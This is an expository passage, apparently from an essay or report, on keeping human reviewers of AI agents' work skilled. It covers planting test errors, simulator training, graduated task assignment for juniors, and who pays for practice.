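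Managers can also plant errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would show whether reviewers are paying attention, and missed errors could prompt a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing how often a system fails, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting only a few errors, and explaining them to the reviewer straight afterwards, might avoid this loss of trust.

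Measuring a loss of skill this way takes many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items could distinguish a strong team from a mediocre one, but would miss the decline they expect over a single period. The test would also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

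Simulators have the best experimental support, though it comes from medical training and not from overseeing AI. They also can't prepare people for faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of set responses. If she was right, good training for rare failures would develop general ability as well as knowledge of the system.

These measures produce new experts only if someone also trains beginners. Tomašev and colleagues propose that software that divides work between people and AI should give people some of it to maintain their skills. The software would track what each junior can do and assign tasks slightly beyond that level, with AI helping less as the junior improved. Nobody has tested such a system at work. The nearest evidence is the high-school maths experiment, where a tutor that gave hints prevented a loss of learning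 but added no measurable gain.

Employers also have to be willing to pay for practice. A task that an agent could finish in ten minutes might take a junior all day and a senior colleague another hour to correct. Becker's theory of training predicts that a firm will be reluctant to bear this cost if other firms can hire the junior afterwards. Dedicated training posts have the same problem. Nuclear operators and airlines pay for practice partly because regulators require their competitors to do so too, but no comparable rule covers the people who review an AI agent's code.
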